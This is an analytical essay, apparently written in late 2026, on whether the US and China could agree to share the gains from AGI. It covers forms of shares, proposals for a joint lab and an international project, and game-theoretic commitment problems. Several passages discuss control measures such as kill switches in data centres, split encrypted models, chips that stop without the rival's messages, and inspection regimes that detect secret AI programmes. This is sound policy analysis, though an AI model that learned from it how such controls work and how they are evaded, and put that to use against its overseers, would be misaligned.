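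The gap looks much larger on harder tests. In July, British and American government testers scored the Chinese model Kimi K3 at 32.2% for cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2% for top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In late October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis added real software engineering, scientific research and more unpublished questions to its general index. By December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth with 47 (祁, 2026, *美国大模型为何再度领先*). The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version, so the new test accounts for much of the apparent change. 祁 thinks the new version is a better guide to what matters, such as whether a model can work alone for long periods.

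The US government is also trying to widen the gap. Chinese companies had been using advanced American chips without importing them, by renting them in foreign data centres. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires a licence to supply such chips to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

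American labs have meanwhile become better at preventing distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that this helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model. The new rule could push the release into 2027. Another Chinese lab, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas. Chinese labs were already short of computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Z.AI and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined.

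The lead could still shrink. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) argues that a setback at one lab matters less for China because it has dozens of strong developers, while the United States has three champions. The lead also rests partly on export policy, so it can change when the policy does. The chip rule is interim and open to public comment until January 19, and it formally repeals most of a broader rule that the previous administration had issued less than two years earlier.

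None of these measures gives either state's probability of winning, because that also depends on how much time is left for the lead to change. As a rough illustration, suppose the American lead is eight months and each year's events shift it by a random amount drawn from a bell curve.

| Typical shift in the lead per year | US chance if the race ends in one year | US chance if the race ends in four years |
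|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 98% | 84% |
| 8 months | 84% | 69% |

At 69%, both states in the standard example would accept an even split, and about 94% of the prize is surplus. At 98%, the United States would refuse an even split, and the surplus is only about 19%. Officials who agree on the size of the American lead could therefore still disagree about whether the United States should accept half, if some expect AGI next year and others expect it in 2030.

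## What a guaranteed share would consist of

A treaty that promised each state half of "the gains from AGI" would not specify what the winner had to hand over. The gains might include company profits, data centres, copies of the AI itself, new weapons and eventually energy from space. The standard example counts all of these in the same units, but shares of equal size can leave two states in very different positions, depending on what the shares contain.

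Suppose the prize of 10,000 units consists of 6,000 units of ordinary wealth and 4,000 units of computing power. The winner could keep all the computing power and 1,000 units of wealth, give its rival the other 5,000, and truthfully claim to have shared equally. The rival would be rich but might be unable to defend itself. The states could avoid this by halving each component, but some are much harder to halve than others.

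### Six kinds of claim

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Dennis and colleagues, classifies ways of sharing AI's benefits by stage of production. A country can share the resources that go into AI (such as chips, data and skilled people), access to finished systems, or the money those systems earn. The classification is mainly about helping poorer countries, but it covers much of what rivals could promise each other. A pool could also give its members votes over a joint project or rights to resources in space.

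| Form of share | Can states divide it? | Can they measure it? | Can the winner withhold it? | Does it provide security? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Easily | Easily, though prices may change | Yes, before each payment | Only if someone will sell the means of defence |
| Company shares | Easily | Yes, if the accounts are honest | Yes, through taxes or seizure | Weakly |
| Computing power | Yes | Fairly well, by counting chips | Yes if rented, less easily once delivered | Strongly, with good models and enough electricity |
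| Access to models | Yes, because copies are nearly free | Poorly, since the winner may have a better model | Yes if online, but not once copied | Strongly, if the model is unrestricted and up to date |
| Votes | Yes, but the voting rule matters more than the number | Exactly | Yes, by ignoring the result | Only if they can block hostile acts |
| Resources in space | In principle | Hardly at all today | Yes, by getting there first | Perhaps in the long run |

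The claims that are easiest to divide tend to provide the least security. A state could receive a trillion dollars and still be unable to buy advanced chips if the winner controlled the supply. Computing power is more useful for defence, but Dennis and colleagues point out that chips have limited value to a country without the people to use them. Chips also become outdated. If the winner doubled its computing power every year while the loser's stayed the same, an equal split would become eight to one after three years. States would therefore need a continuing claim on new chips, which the winner could withhold in any year.

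Space is harder still, because nobody has settled who could own anything there. One of the three possibilities Forethought considers is that governments might auction rights to sunlight or stars, as they did with radio frequencies. The first American frequency auction raised more than $600 million, although people had treated the first serious proposal for such auctions as a joke. If space went to auction, a state with twice the money could buy twice as much of it, so a share of the money would be enough to secure a share of space.

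The winner might instead give its own citizens tradable certificates to the stars. If these came to be most of the world's wealth, a treaty that divided only company profits would divide little of it. Finally, a public agency might manage the resources and forbid anyone to sell them, in which case the loser could influence their use only through votes. Since nobody knows which system will apply, a treaty would have to cover space explicitly.

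### A fixed sum or a fixed fraction

The size of the prize is also unknown. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1,000 units or 100,000, and that the loser of a race gets 1 unit either way. Two states with logarithmic utility and even odds of winning would each value racing as much as a guaranteed 100 units, as in the standard example. The table compares racing with three treaties.

| What the loser receives | If the prize is 1,000 | If the prize is 100,000 | Value to each state beforehand |
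|---|---|---|---|
| No share | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| A fixed 500 units | 500 | 500 | about 1,900 |
| Half of the prize | 500 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| A third of the prize, but at least 500 units | 500 | 33,333 | about 4,900 |

A fixed sum protects the loser from poverty but can leave it far behind the winner, which a fixed fraction prevents. If the prize is 100,000 units and the loser is guaranteed 500, it has about a two-hundredth of what the winner has. A state that needs a third of its rival's resources to deter an attack would be safe with half the prize, whatever its size, but would be safe with 500 units only if the prize was small.

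A fixed sum is better protection against a disappointing prize. If the treaty guaranteed 700 units, the loser would get 700 even from a prize of 1,000, and the winner would keep only 300. But the winner could not pay more than 1,000 from that prize, so the guaranteed sum has to be modest. The best fixed sum for these two states is about 670 units, and each would value that treaty at less than 2,000. A fixed sum makes more sense when the other side is nearly indifferent to risk. It might also suit a small country that could never match a superpower's army and mainly wants to pay for hospitals and pensions.

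Negotiators would also have to decide what the sum should be measured in. A guaranteed $10 trillion might buy far more medicine after AGI than before, but fewer chips if everyone wanted them.

### Rising obligations on profits

Under the windfall clause of O'Keefe and colleagues, a company gives a rising fraction of its profits to humanity at large. The company keeps the AI and decides how to use it, and no rival company or state has a right to any of the money.

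With the proposed brackets, a company whose profits equalled 1% of world output would owe 0.9% of them. At 10% of world output it would owe about 18% of its profits, and at 50% about 44%. A treaty between states that copied these rates would share the most extreme gains but leave the losing states almost uninsured against a smaller victory. Even a gain of 1% of world output could be dangerous, because it is roughly what the United States spends on its armed forces each year.

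What a company owes also depends on the size of the world economy. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company with profits of $5 trillion owes about $488 billion. If the world economy were twice as large, the same profits would fall into a lower bracket and the company would owe only about $45 billion. A country that missed the boom would therefore receive less help as it fell further behind.

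O'Keefe and colleagues calculate that a promise to pay that sum every year forever would cost a company with a 1% chance of such profits by 2060 about $650 million today, discounted at 10% a year. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. The same promise would cost a great power with a 50% chance of winning fifty times as much.

Profits are also easy to understate. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and creative accounting, but a company could also avoid the clause honestly by spending all its revenue on new data centres. It would then report no profit while becoming more powerful every year. A rival state would have no claim on those data centres or the models they ran, so the clause would not insure it against military inferiority even if the company made every donation it owed.

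### One laboratory for two rivals

Sharing the AI itself would address that problem more directly. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging one of the most successful AI companies from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would direct their AI investment to the new lab, which would recruit the best researchers from each country and aim to stay ahead of every other developer.

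The lab would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese version, each suited to its country's politics and values. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally. Otherwise, a state could have the world's best model but run ten thousand times fewer copies than its rival.

The argument relies on a difference between AI and nuclear weapons. A country that gives up weapons can spend the money on something else, but one that gives up advanced AI also loses new medicines and economic growth. AI is easier to share, because one country's use of a model does not prevent another from using it. In principle, whichever country was ahead could give its rival a copy at almost no cost. But it could keep a better model secret and share an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib propose making the joint lab the best in the world, so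 that both countries know they have the best model.

This would remove the need, in the standard example, for the winner to make a large payment, because both states would receive each new model as it appeared. The total might also exceed 10,000 units, since both could use the same discoveries in full. However, although copying a model is free, a leader that gave away its best model would also give away its lead, and a state that cared mainly about rank would regard that as a very great loss.

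Equal computing power does not guarantee equal strength either. If American engineers learned to run the model three times as efficiently, the United States would have three times as many working copies. It might also have more factories and robots to build what the model designs. The arrangement would leave each state exposed to these differences and to a secret national project that overtook the joint lab. Both countries would also depend on the same base model, so a hidden flaw in it could harm both at once. Countries outside the partnership would have no share.

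### Equity and votes in an international project

A joint project with more members needs rules for dividing profits and control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes unusually specific ones, modelled on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would stop training frontier models outside the project without its permission, and would hire one or more companies to build AGI for them.

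| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Other countries, companies and individuals that buy in | 23% |

Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. Half of the 10% for countries in good standing would be split equally among them, and the other half in proportion to population. To be in good standing, a country would have to refrain from unauthorised frontier training and from attacking members. Countries in good standing would also get restricted access to models, trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a "fair share" of newly valuable resources. Other countries would lose all AI-related trade.

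China could join later and buy equity. If it stayed out but followed the rules, it would receive about 0.9% of the profits, mostly because of its large population. That would be about 90 units if the profits made up the entire prize of 10,000 units. China would prefer this share to racing if its chance of winning was below about 49% under logarithmic utility, or below about 9% under square-root utility. The offer is therefore adequate only for a rival that is very averse to risk or already far behind.

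Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States, with 52%, could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States and the other founders would together have 67%, just enough. But companies' equity would carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the equity for countries in good standing carried no votes either, the United States would have 52 of the 67 voting points, or about 78%, enough to make major decisions alone.

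Forethought's main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, so any four of the nine could block one regardless of their equity. The plain-English draft treaty at the end omits this rule, although it may matter more to the smaller founders than their equity does.

Those eight founders would each get, on average, a little under 2% of the profits, or about 190 units of the standard prize. That is far more than a loser's 1 unit, but it leaves them much weaker than the United States. To compensate, the proposal would give every founder access to kill switches in the project's data centres and split the encrypted model among them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the same note, suggests a milder alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

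Another gap is that the treaty would be interim, with final terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. The members might therefore renegotiate their shares after one of them had become much stronger, when insurance would be most valuable and hardest to obtain. In the newsletter version, the author also expresses growing doubts that such a project is desirable, and now gives more weight to the possibilities that an intelligence explosion will be fairly mild and that commercial incentives will be enough to make AI safe.

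### Buying shares in the winner

States might avoid designing a new organisation by using the stock market. Bostrom (2025) proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that one or more companies build AGI while people and governments around the world buy shares in them. He calls the model "basically the status quo", since foreign investors can already buy into parts of the AI industry. The ideal version would encourage even rivals to invest, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country.

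A claim on profits may come with little control over the company. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote, others ten and others a thousand. If 1% of a company's shares had a thousand votes each and the rest had one, a country that owned a fifth of the company in one-vote shares would cast less than 2% of the votes. The host government would still regulate the company and could stop it from selling a product.

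The host would also collect most of the tax. With a 25% tax on profits, a foreign government with 20% of the shares would receive at most 15% of pre-tax profits, while the US government would receive 25% without owning any shares. Bostrom acknowledges this is a reason for other countries to prefer a project like Intelsat. But he thinks investors may trust ordinary property law more than a new treaty, especially if the shareholders include influential people in the host country, who would lose money if the government seized the company.

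Staffing is another point in favour of a company. Bostrom argues that an international lab with researchers from many countries would struggle to stop them from stealing models or code. Goldstein and Salib welcome leaks between American and Chinese researchers because the lab they propose is meant to keep both countries level, but others could still steal from it.

Shares would still leave a state uninsured against strategic loss. Bostrom says they would not guarantee a rival's position in the world if the United States restricted exports of advanced AI. China could receive dividends from an American company whose best systems it was not allowed to use. Bostrom expects foreign ownership to make rivals somewhat less desperate to win, but not to persuade them to abandon their own programmes.

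Buying shares also differs from pooling because the buyer pays for them rather than promising a share of its own winnings. Two governments could turn the model into a pool by exchanging shares. Suppose one American and one Chinese company are competing for the prize, and each state trades a 20% stake in its own company for 20% of the other. The winner would end up with 8,000 units and the loser with 2,000. With logarithmic utility, each state would value that arrangement at 4,000 guaranteed units, forty times as much as racing. But the loser would have only a quarter of the winner's resources, too little for a state that needed a third to be safe. That state would need a stake of at least 25%, even if it could convert all its dividends into defence.

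Bostrom also considers whether such claims are necessary. If AGI opened up the resources of space, one owner of a thousand galaxies could give every living person ten solar systems by donating 0.1% of them. That might satisfy anyone who only wanted to live well, but not people who wanted to be ahead of others. A government that relied on the generosity of an unknown winner would also be taking a great risk.

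### Supremacy and the joint veto

Military supremacy can't be shared in any of these ways. If two states each command half of an overwhelming force, neither is supreme. They can't take turns either, because whichever went first could use its supremacy to refuse to give the other a turn.

The two governments could instead require that both consent before anyone uses the force. This would satisfy a state that wanted only security, since its rival could not attack without its permission, but a state that wanted to rule would gain only the assurance that nobody else could. Joint control therefore works only for states that can accept that neither will be supreme. It also requires a real veto. In Forethought's project, other members would have no veto in ordinary votes, because the United States could win those even if everyone else objected.

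Vetoes can be wasteful because two rivals will often disagree about harmless projects too. Suppose their disagreements destroyed nine-tenths of the prize and left each with 500 units. States with logarithmic utility would still prefer that to a race, which they value at 100 units, but states with square-root utility value the race at 2,550 and would prefer it. Negotiators could reduce the waste by limiting the veto to weapons and other military uses and dividing everything else. However, the same general-purpose AI can plan a factory or a missile attack, so the two sides would have to agree on which uses were military.

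### One superintelligence for both sides

A more radical idea is for states to share a single decision-maker. In March 2026 a commenter called OscarD, replying to Forethought's summary of its paper, proposed that the United States and China jointly build a "consensus" superintelligence to manage humanity's resources in space. Each country's values would have some guaranteed influence over the superintelligence's decisions, as parties have in a parliament.

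OscarD worries more than Forethought does about leaving two rival powers in place. The two powers might threaten each other, fight, or waste resources in a rush to claim them. A single system could find compromises between American and Chinese values more easily than two could, and it would not need a separate body to enforce a division.

In a bolder version, the two countries would agree on a few moral principles, or only on a process for moral reflection. They would train the system on both Western and Chinese texts and then let it act on its own conclusions. OscarD suggests each side should find this attractive because each believes honest reflection would prove it right. That confidence would make this deal easier to reach, although it makes a fixed split harder to agree on.

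But this version brings back the lottery that pooling was meant to remove. Suppose each side thinks there is a 70% chance that the system will adopt its values and devote all 10,000 units to them, and that otherwise that side will be left with the equivalent of 1 unit. With logarithmic utility, each side values that gamble at only 631 guaranteed units, far less than the 5,000 it would get from an even split. If each side's values were guaranteed a quarter of the resources and reflection decided the other half, each would value the arrangement at about 5,390 units, slightly more than an even split. So the bolder version appeals to cautious states only if it keeps most of the insurance. A government that sincerely wanted to follow the better argument might not see it as a loss if the system adopted the other side's values, but few governments have shown that attitude toward their own ideology.

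Another commenter, Michael Dickens, objected that two countries able to cooperate this closely should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus on how to make it safe. After that, he would welcome a global agreement on the system's goals. The objection is especially strong against a single shared system, because a design mistake would affect both sides and no independent power would remain to correct it. OscarD concedes that the proposal is far outside what governments would consider today, but thinks it is not much less feasible than dividing resources.

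### What governments have offered

As of December 2026, it is unclear whether any government has offered a rival a guaranteed share of the gains from AGI, or asked for one. The US–China dialogue is supposed to cover benefits as well as risks, but neither of the two concrete items reported for it would divide the benefits. The governments may have discussed more in private.

Official support for sharing AI's benefits has taken other forms. Dennis and colleagues, writing in early 2025, cite a United Nations advisory body that favoured sharing to promote development and national self-determination. Officials in the Trump administration supported wider access to American AI to counter adversaries' influence. The sums committed to such efforts were small. The US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI technology.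 Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed about $100 million to AI for development in Africa.

These programmes give poorer countries money or access, but they don't give a competitor a right to a share of the gains from AGI. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States might offer rivals limited benefits to reassure them that their basic interests were safe, but expect such an offer to face greater political and security obstacles than aid. Current American policy on chips tends to restrict rivals' access. Goldstein and Salib propose giving China equal computing power, which would require Washington to reverse its November rule on chips in foreign data centres.

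## Whether the winner would pay

A pool requires the winner to give up the most, just when it has become the hardest state to compel. Suppose two states sign an even split in the standard example and A wins. A now holds 10,000 units and owes B 5,000, while B holds 1 unit and cannot force A to pay. A would gain nothing by paying, so if it cares only about its own resources, it will keep everything. B can foresee this before signing. If each state is certain that the other would refuse to pay, the treaty changes nothing, and each still faces a gamble it values the same as 100 guaranteed units, instead of having a guaranteed 5,000.

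This is a commitment problem. Both states would gain from binding themselves now to share, but each expects the winner to profit later by breaking the agreement. The problem would exist even if neither state kept secrets or overestimated its chance of winning, so better information can't solve it.

If utility is logarithmic, the temptation to refuse is smaller than it looks. Paying would lower A's utility from 4 to 3.70, so A would pay if refusing lowered its utility by at least 0.30, the equivalent of losing half its resources. The diminishing returns that make a state want insurance also mean that the winner would hardly miss the second 5,000 units, and a government with some sense of honour might hand them over. With square-root utility, paying takes away 29 of the 99 points that separate victory from defeat. Rivalry makes the winner much less willing to pay. If A dislikes B's success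 half as much as it values its own, paying lowers A's utility by 2.15 points on the logarithmic scale, seven times as much as without rivalry.

States usually keep agreements partly because they fear sanctions or a bad reputation. Forethought points out that neither would matter much to a state with a decisive strategic advantage. States can break promises even for ordinary advantages, as Louis XIV did when he broke his agreement to divide the Spanish inheritance.

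### Why shifts in power defeat bargains

Fearon's 1995 article on the causes of war describes the same problem between a rising state and a declining one. The declining state may attack even if its rival does not want to fight, because it fears the terms it will have to accept once the rival is stronger. The rising state would promise generous terms to avoid the war, but nobody could hold it to that promise.

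Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when such promises fail. A strong state can use its current power to lock in a share of future benefits. To dissuade it, the other side must promise it at least that share. If power shifts far and fast enough, the other side will want to break the promise.

Take two states that share an income of 100 units a year. Each values next year's income at 90% of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 1,000 units today. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning it all in a war that would destroy a fifth of it, which makes fighting worth 0.6 × 800, or 480 units. Next year its chance will be only 10%, and fighting will be worth 80. From then on, the rising state can keep the peace by giving it a stream worth just 80 units. The best believable offer today is therefore all of this year's income plus that stream:

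100 + 0.9 × 80 = 172.

That is far below 480, so the declining state attacks, although the war wastes 200 units. If its chance of victory instead fell from 60% to 10% in seven equal yearly steps, the rising state could compensate it enough each year to avoid the war.

Powell finds this mechanism in preventive wars, in surprise attacks by states that gain from striking first, and in disputes over anything that affects later bargaining power. Computing power is one such thing, because a state that gives up chips in one deal is easier to exploit in the next. An intelligence explosion would also shift power extremely far and fast. A laggard that expected no payment might therefore attack the leader's data centres while it still could.

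### Insurance without courts

Economists have studied a milder version of the problem, in which people insure one another without a court to make them pay. *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1993) models two people who receive uncertain incomes in every period. Neither can hide their income, and whoever does well can choose to help the other. The worst punishment for refusing is that neither ever helps the other again, so a lucky person pays only if the future insurance is worth more to them than the money.

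The small example of two parties who hold 100 and 25 units shows how patient they need to be. Let them draw lots again in every period, with square-root utility as before. The lucky party has a utility of 10 if it keeps everything and 7.91 if it shares equally, so refusing gains it 2.09 now. Refusing also ends the arrangement, which lowers its average utility in each later period from 7.91 to 7.5, a loss of 0.41. If it values each period at a fraction β of the one before, it will share if

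0.41 × β / (1 − β) ≥ 2.09,

which means that β must be at least about 84%.

Less patient parties can still share something whenever β is above 67%, because the lucky party loses little by giving away its first unit and the other party gains a good deal. At 75%, the lucky party would be willing to hand over about 17 units, less than half of the 37.5 that equal shares require. Kocherlakota's *Implications of efficient risk sharing without commitment* (1996), the published successor to the earlier paper, proves that sufficiently patient people end up sharing fully in the long run, while the best arrangement that less patient people can sustain always leaves some risk uninsured.

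All of this relies on luck changing between periods. The next table shows what happens if the parties usually keep their positions and only occasionally draw lots again.

| Chance of a fresh draw in each later period | Patience needed for equal sharing |
|---|---|
| 100% | 84% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 98.1% |
| 1% | 99.8% |
| None | No degree of patience is enough |

If the draw happens once and is permanent, the winner gains 2.09 in every period by refusing to pay and never needs help itself. A more patient winner is no more willing to pay, because the agreement would only require it to make more payments later.

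Fear of future defeat gives the winner a reason to pay only if the race repeats. If the states in the standard example raced again in every period, each would keep paying as long as it valued the next period at least 15% as much as the present one, because losing is so terrible. But a race for a decisive strategic advantage is as close to a one-time race with a permanent result as politics is likely to get.

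### What villagers manage

Farmers in poor villages insure one another in this way, but only partly. If they pooled their risks completely, a household's consumption would depend on the whole village's harvest, not its own. The economist Robert Townsend tested this with data from three Indian villages and found that full pooling described them fairly well, but that a household's own income still affected its consumption. Other researchers have rejected the hypothesis of full pooling in Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Thailand, northern Nigeria, the Philippines and Pakistan.

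*Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) uses the Indian data to test whether households' freedom to leave could explain the gap. In its model, households keep to a fixed way of sharing until a lucky household would do better by leaving. The others then improve that household's terms just enough to keep it in, partly by promising it more later. Help therefore works rather like a loan that neighbours may extend or forgive, without collateral or paperwork.

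This model predicted consumption better than full pooling in all three villages. It fully accounted for how a household's consumption responded to changes in its income, but it overestimated how much richer households consumed. The villages are good evidence that people can sustain partial insurance without courts, but poor evidence about whether the winner of an AGI race would pay, because the race would happen only once and the winner would not have to keep dealing with the states it had let down.

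Ligon and colleagues also show that large enough direct penalties, such as social stigma or a reprimand from the village council, can sustain full insurance however impatient the households are. This result is more useful for a single race. States that want the winner to pay could therefore either prevent the race from ending in one decisive draw or make refusing worse for the winner than paying.

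### The price of an unreliable promise

No arrangement will make payment certain, so states need to know how much doubt a deal can bear. That depends on what they give up by signing. Consider a state with even odds that agrees to stop its own AGI programme in return for a share of its rival's gains. If the rival pays with probability h and otherwise leaves it with 1 unit, then with logarithmic utility it needs a promised share s for which

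h × log s ≥ 2.

The smallest such share is 10^(2/h) units. In the last column of the table, both states instead stay in the race and sign an even-split agreement that holds with probability h.

| Chance that the winner pays | Smallest promise for a state that stops racing (logarithmic) | Smallest promise for a state that stops racing (square root) | Value of an even split if both keep racing (logarithmic) |
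|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 units | 2,550 units | 5,000 units |
| 90% | 167 units | 3,136 units | 3,380 units |
| 75% | 464 units | 4,489 units | 1,880 units |
| 60% | 2,154 units | 6,972 units | 1,046 units |
| 50% | 10,000 units | 10,000 units | 707 units |

The share a state would demand to stop racing rises steeply as it becomes less confident that its rival would hand the share over. If the state has a 50% chance of winning and the promise has a 50% chance of being kept, it would demand the entire prize, whichever utility function it has, because accepting would give it the same odds of the same prize as racing. In general, no promise can persuade a state to stop racing if the rival is less likely to keep it than the state was to win.

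States that keep racing can tolerate much more doubt. Even a promise with a 50% chance of being kept raises the value of each state's position from 100 units to about 700. But if a government would certainly pay after winning, an even split is better for it than racing without a deal only if its rival has at least an 8% chance of paying, assuming logarithmic utility, or a 42% chance, assuming square-root utility. A risk-neutral government would not sign.

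The winner is also more likely to pay if it owes less. If it owes 1,000 units instead of 5,000, it gains about 85% less utility by refusing. But each state would value the smaller deal, if it held, at 3,000 guaranteed units, two-fifths less than the even split.

### Growing in small steps

Forethought first suggests turning the single race into many small rounds. The two states would expand at an agreed rate, keeping their relative strength roughly constant, and each would retaliate if the other grew too fast. This would give each a continuing reason to keep to the agreement, as farmers who pool risk have. For this to work, each state must see what the other has, both must care enough about the future, and no single violation can be decisive.

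The last condition limits how quickly they can grow. Suppose, as before, that a state needs a third of its rival's resources to deter an attack. If a cheat secretly doubled its resources one more time than agreed, it would have twice as much as its rival, which could still deter an attack. After a second extra doubling it would have four times as much, and the rival no longer could. If the agreed pace is one doubling a year and the cheat manages two, the rival has about 19 months to notice and respond. If the agreed pace is one doubling a month and the cheat again goes twice as fast, the rival has about seven weeks.

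States may also have to stay vulnerable on purpose. The 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences relied on this, since a state that could not shield itself from retaliation had less reason to attack. Forethought suggests that the United States and China might similarly preserve ways of disabling each other's AI, but worries that either could secretly build up the technology to break away.

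*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long inspections could sustain an agreement between two countries to pause research on more capable AI, when the follower is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, because it would have less to copy as it got closer. But both countries keep accumulating chips during the pause, and computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme would therefore catch up in 8.6 months if it began after one year, and in 5.7 if it began after two. In Powell's cases the balance of power visibly shifts, but here the gap between the countries' models stays the same while the time to respond gets shorter.

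Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and its rival does not respond. Inspectors who catch a cheat in time return both countries to the race. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of catching it in time reaches about 32%, since

0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 ≈ 2.5.

As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to find violations faster to keep that chance at 32%, which costs more. In Gan's example, the cost to each country rises from 0.86 at the start to 1.80 after two years. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so the agreement stops being worthwhile in month 18.9.

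| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Inspectors verify that both do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never worthwhile |

The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but the last row shows a problem for pools. Equal strength is attractive because neither state can bully the other, but it also gives each the least time to react. If the two states also have equally capable models, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating state ahead. They can then cooperate only if a cheating state needs a long lead to win. In the example, a pause is never worthwhile if a six-month lead is enough to win. If it takes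 a year's lead, the pause lasts until month 12.4.

Deterrence also depends on the victim's willingness to restart its own programme. In Gan's most dangerous scenario, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than race against it. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough. A government that is terrified of racing may therefore struggle to deter one that isn't.

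### Paying before the race ends

States could reduce the winner's temptation not to pay by handing over part of the payment in advance, but in the standard example each has only 10 units today. If each deposited 5 with a neutral country that would give all 10 to the loser, the loser would have 11 units instead of 1. That would raise the value of each state's position from 100 units to about 330, but still far short of 5,000. It would also work only if the winner didn't seize the deposit.

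A leader could instead pay a laggard to stay out while the race is still under way. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) explains why payments in money would fail. A laggard that received one large sum could take it and race anyway. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once the laggard could no longer catch up, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal.

Payments that depend on a rival's threat to win shrink as that threat fades. In the standard example, a leader whose rival has a 30% chance of winning would give up as much as 9,370 of the 10,000 units to have the race to itself. The leader would give up at most 880 units once the rival's chance has fallen to 1%, and about 90 at 0.1%.

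Stafford and Trager propose a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology and the leader shares some of its other discoveries in return. This knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, so the leader has a lasting reason to continue. Neither side repeats the other's work, and the laggard avoids the leader's mistakes because the leader has already tested what it shares.

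Their model follows two states whose research progresses at an uncertain pace and whose new technologies sometimes harm both. If lesser advances in AI bring only small benefits, the leader can keep the laggard out as long as the laggard is far enough behind. If those benefits are larger and winning the race matters a great deal, the laggard has to be close enough to pose a serious threat. In some cases the gap must therefore be neither too small nor too large. The pact can survive even if neither state can perfectly observe the other's actions.

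The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power under a treaty that forbids most of them to acquire nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build such weapons, and nine have. Stafford and Trager think this help was an important reason countries such as Egypt and Ukraine gave up the option. Alliances also mattered, and critics believe the help spread military know-how.

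The main weakness of such a pact for a pool is that it holds only while the laggard could still catch up, so it cannot make a state that has already won hand over half of the prize. But it could keep the two states close enough that neither wins outright, and the leader would then still have something to fear when payments came due.

### Hostage data centres

States can also discourage a winner from refusing to share by putting valuable assets within each other's reach. The most detailed proposal of this kind is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Plan A is meant to slow AI down, but states could use similar measures to enforce a pool.

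According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the plan is meant to work even if each side expects the other to cheat whenever it can. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move them into data centres that both could audit. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, report that about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare. Monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

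The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, close to China, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep running. If either country broke the deal, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres, ideally without killing anyone.

In a pool, this threat wouldn't need to be certain. A winner with logarithmic utility that owes half of the prize would rather pay than run a risk of more than about 8% of ending up with 1 unit. With square-root utility, the threshold is about 30%. But these figures assume that the hostages include almost everything the winner owns. If the rival can destroy only half of what the winner owns, even certain retaliation leaves the winner no worse off than paying.

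Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that a victim would retaliate. The fear of a response that keeps nuclear powers from firing at each other would also keep each country from destroying a cheat's data centres, so the cheat would succeed. Retaliation could also leave the victim further behind. In the scenario for 2040, the United States has a little under twice as much computing power as China. If both lost their hostage data centres, they would fall back on older chips in storage, and the United States would have ten times as many of those.

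The hostages would also keep growing. Computing power in the scenario rises about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the deal broke down in 2033, an intelligence explosion would be about 25 times faster than without the deal, and if it broke down in 2040, about 600 times faster. A state that took several days to detect a violation and decide how to respond might already have lost. To stop the cheat from quickly rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, so carrying out the threat would wreck most of both economies.

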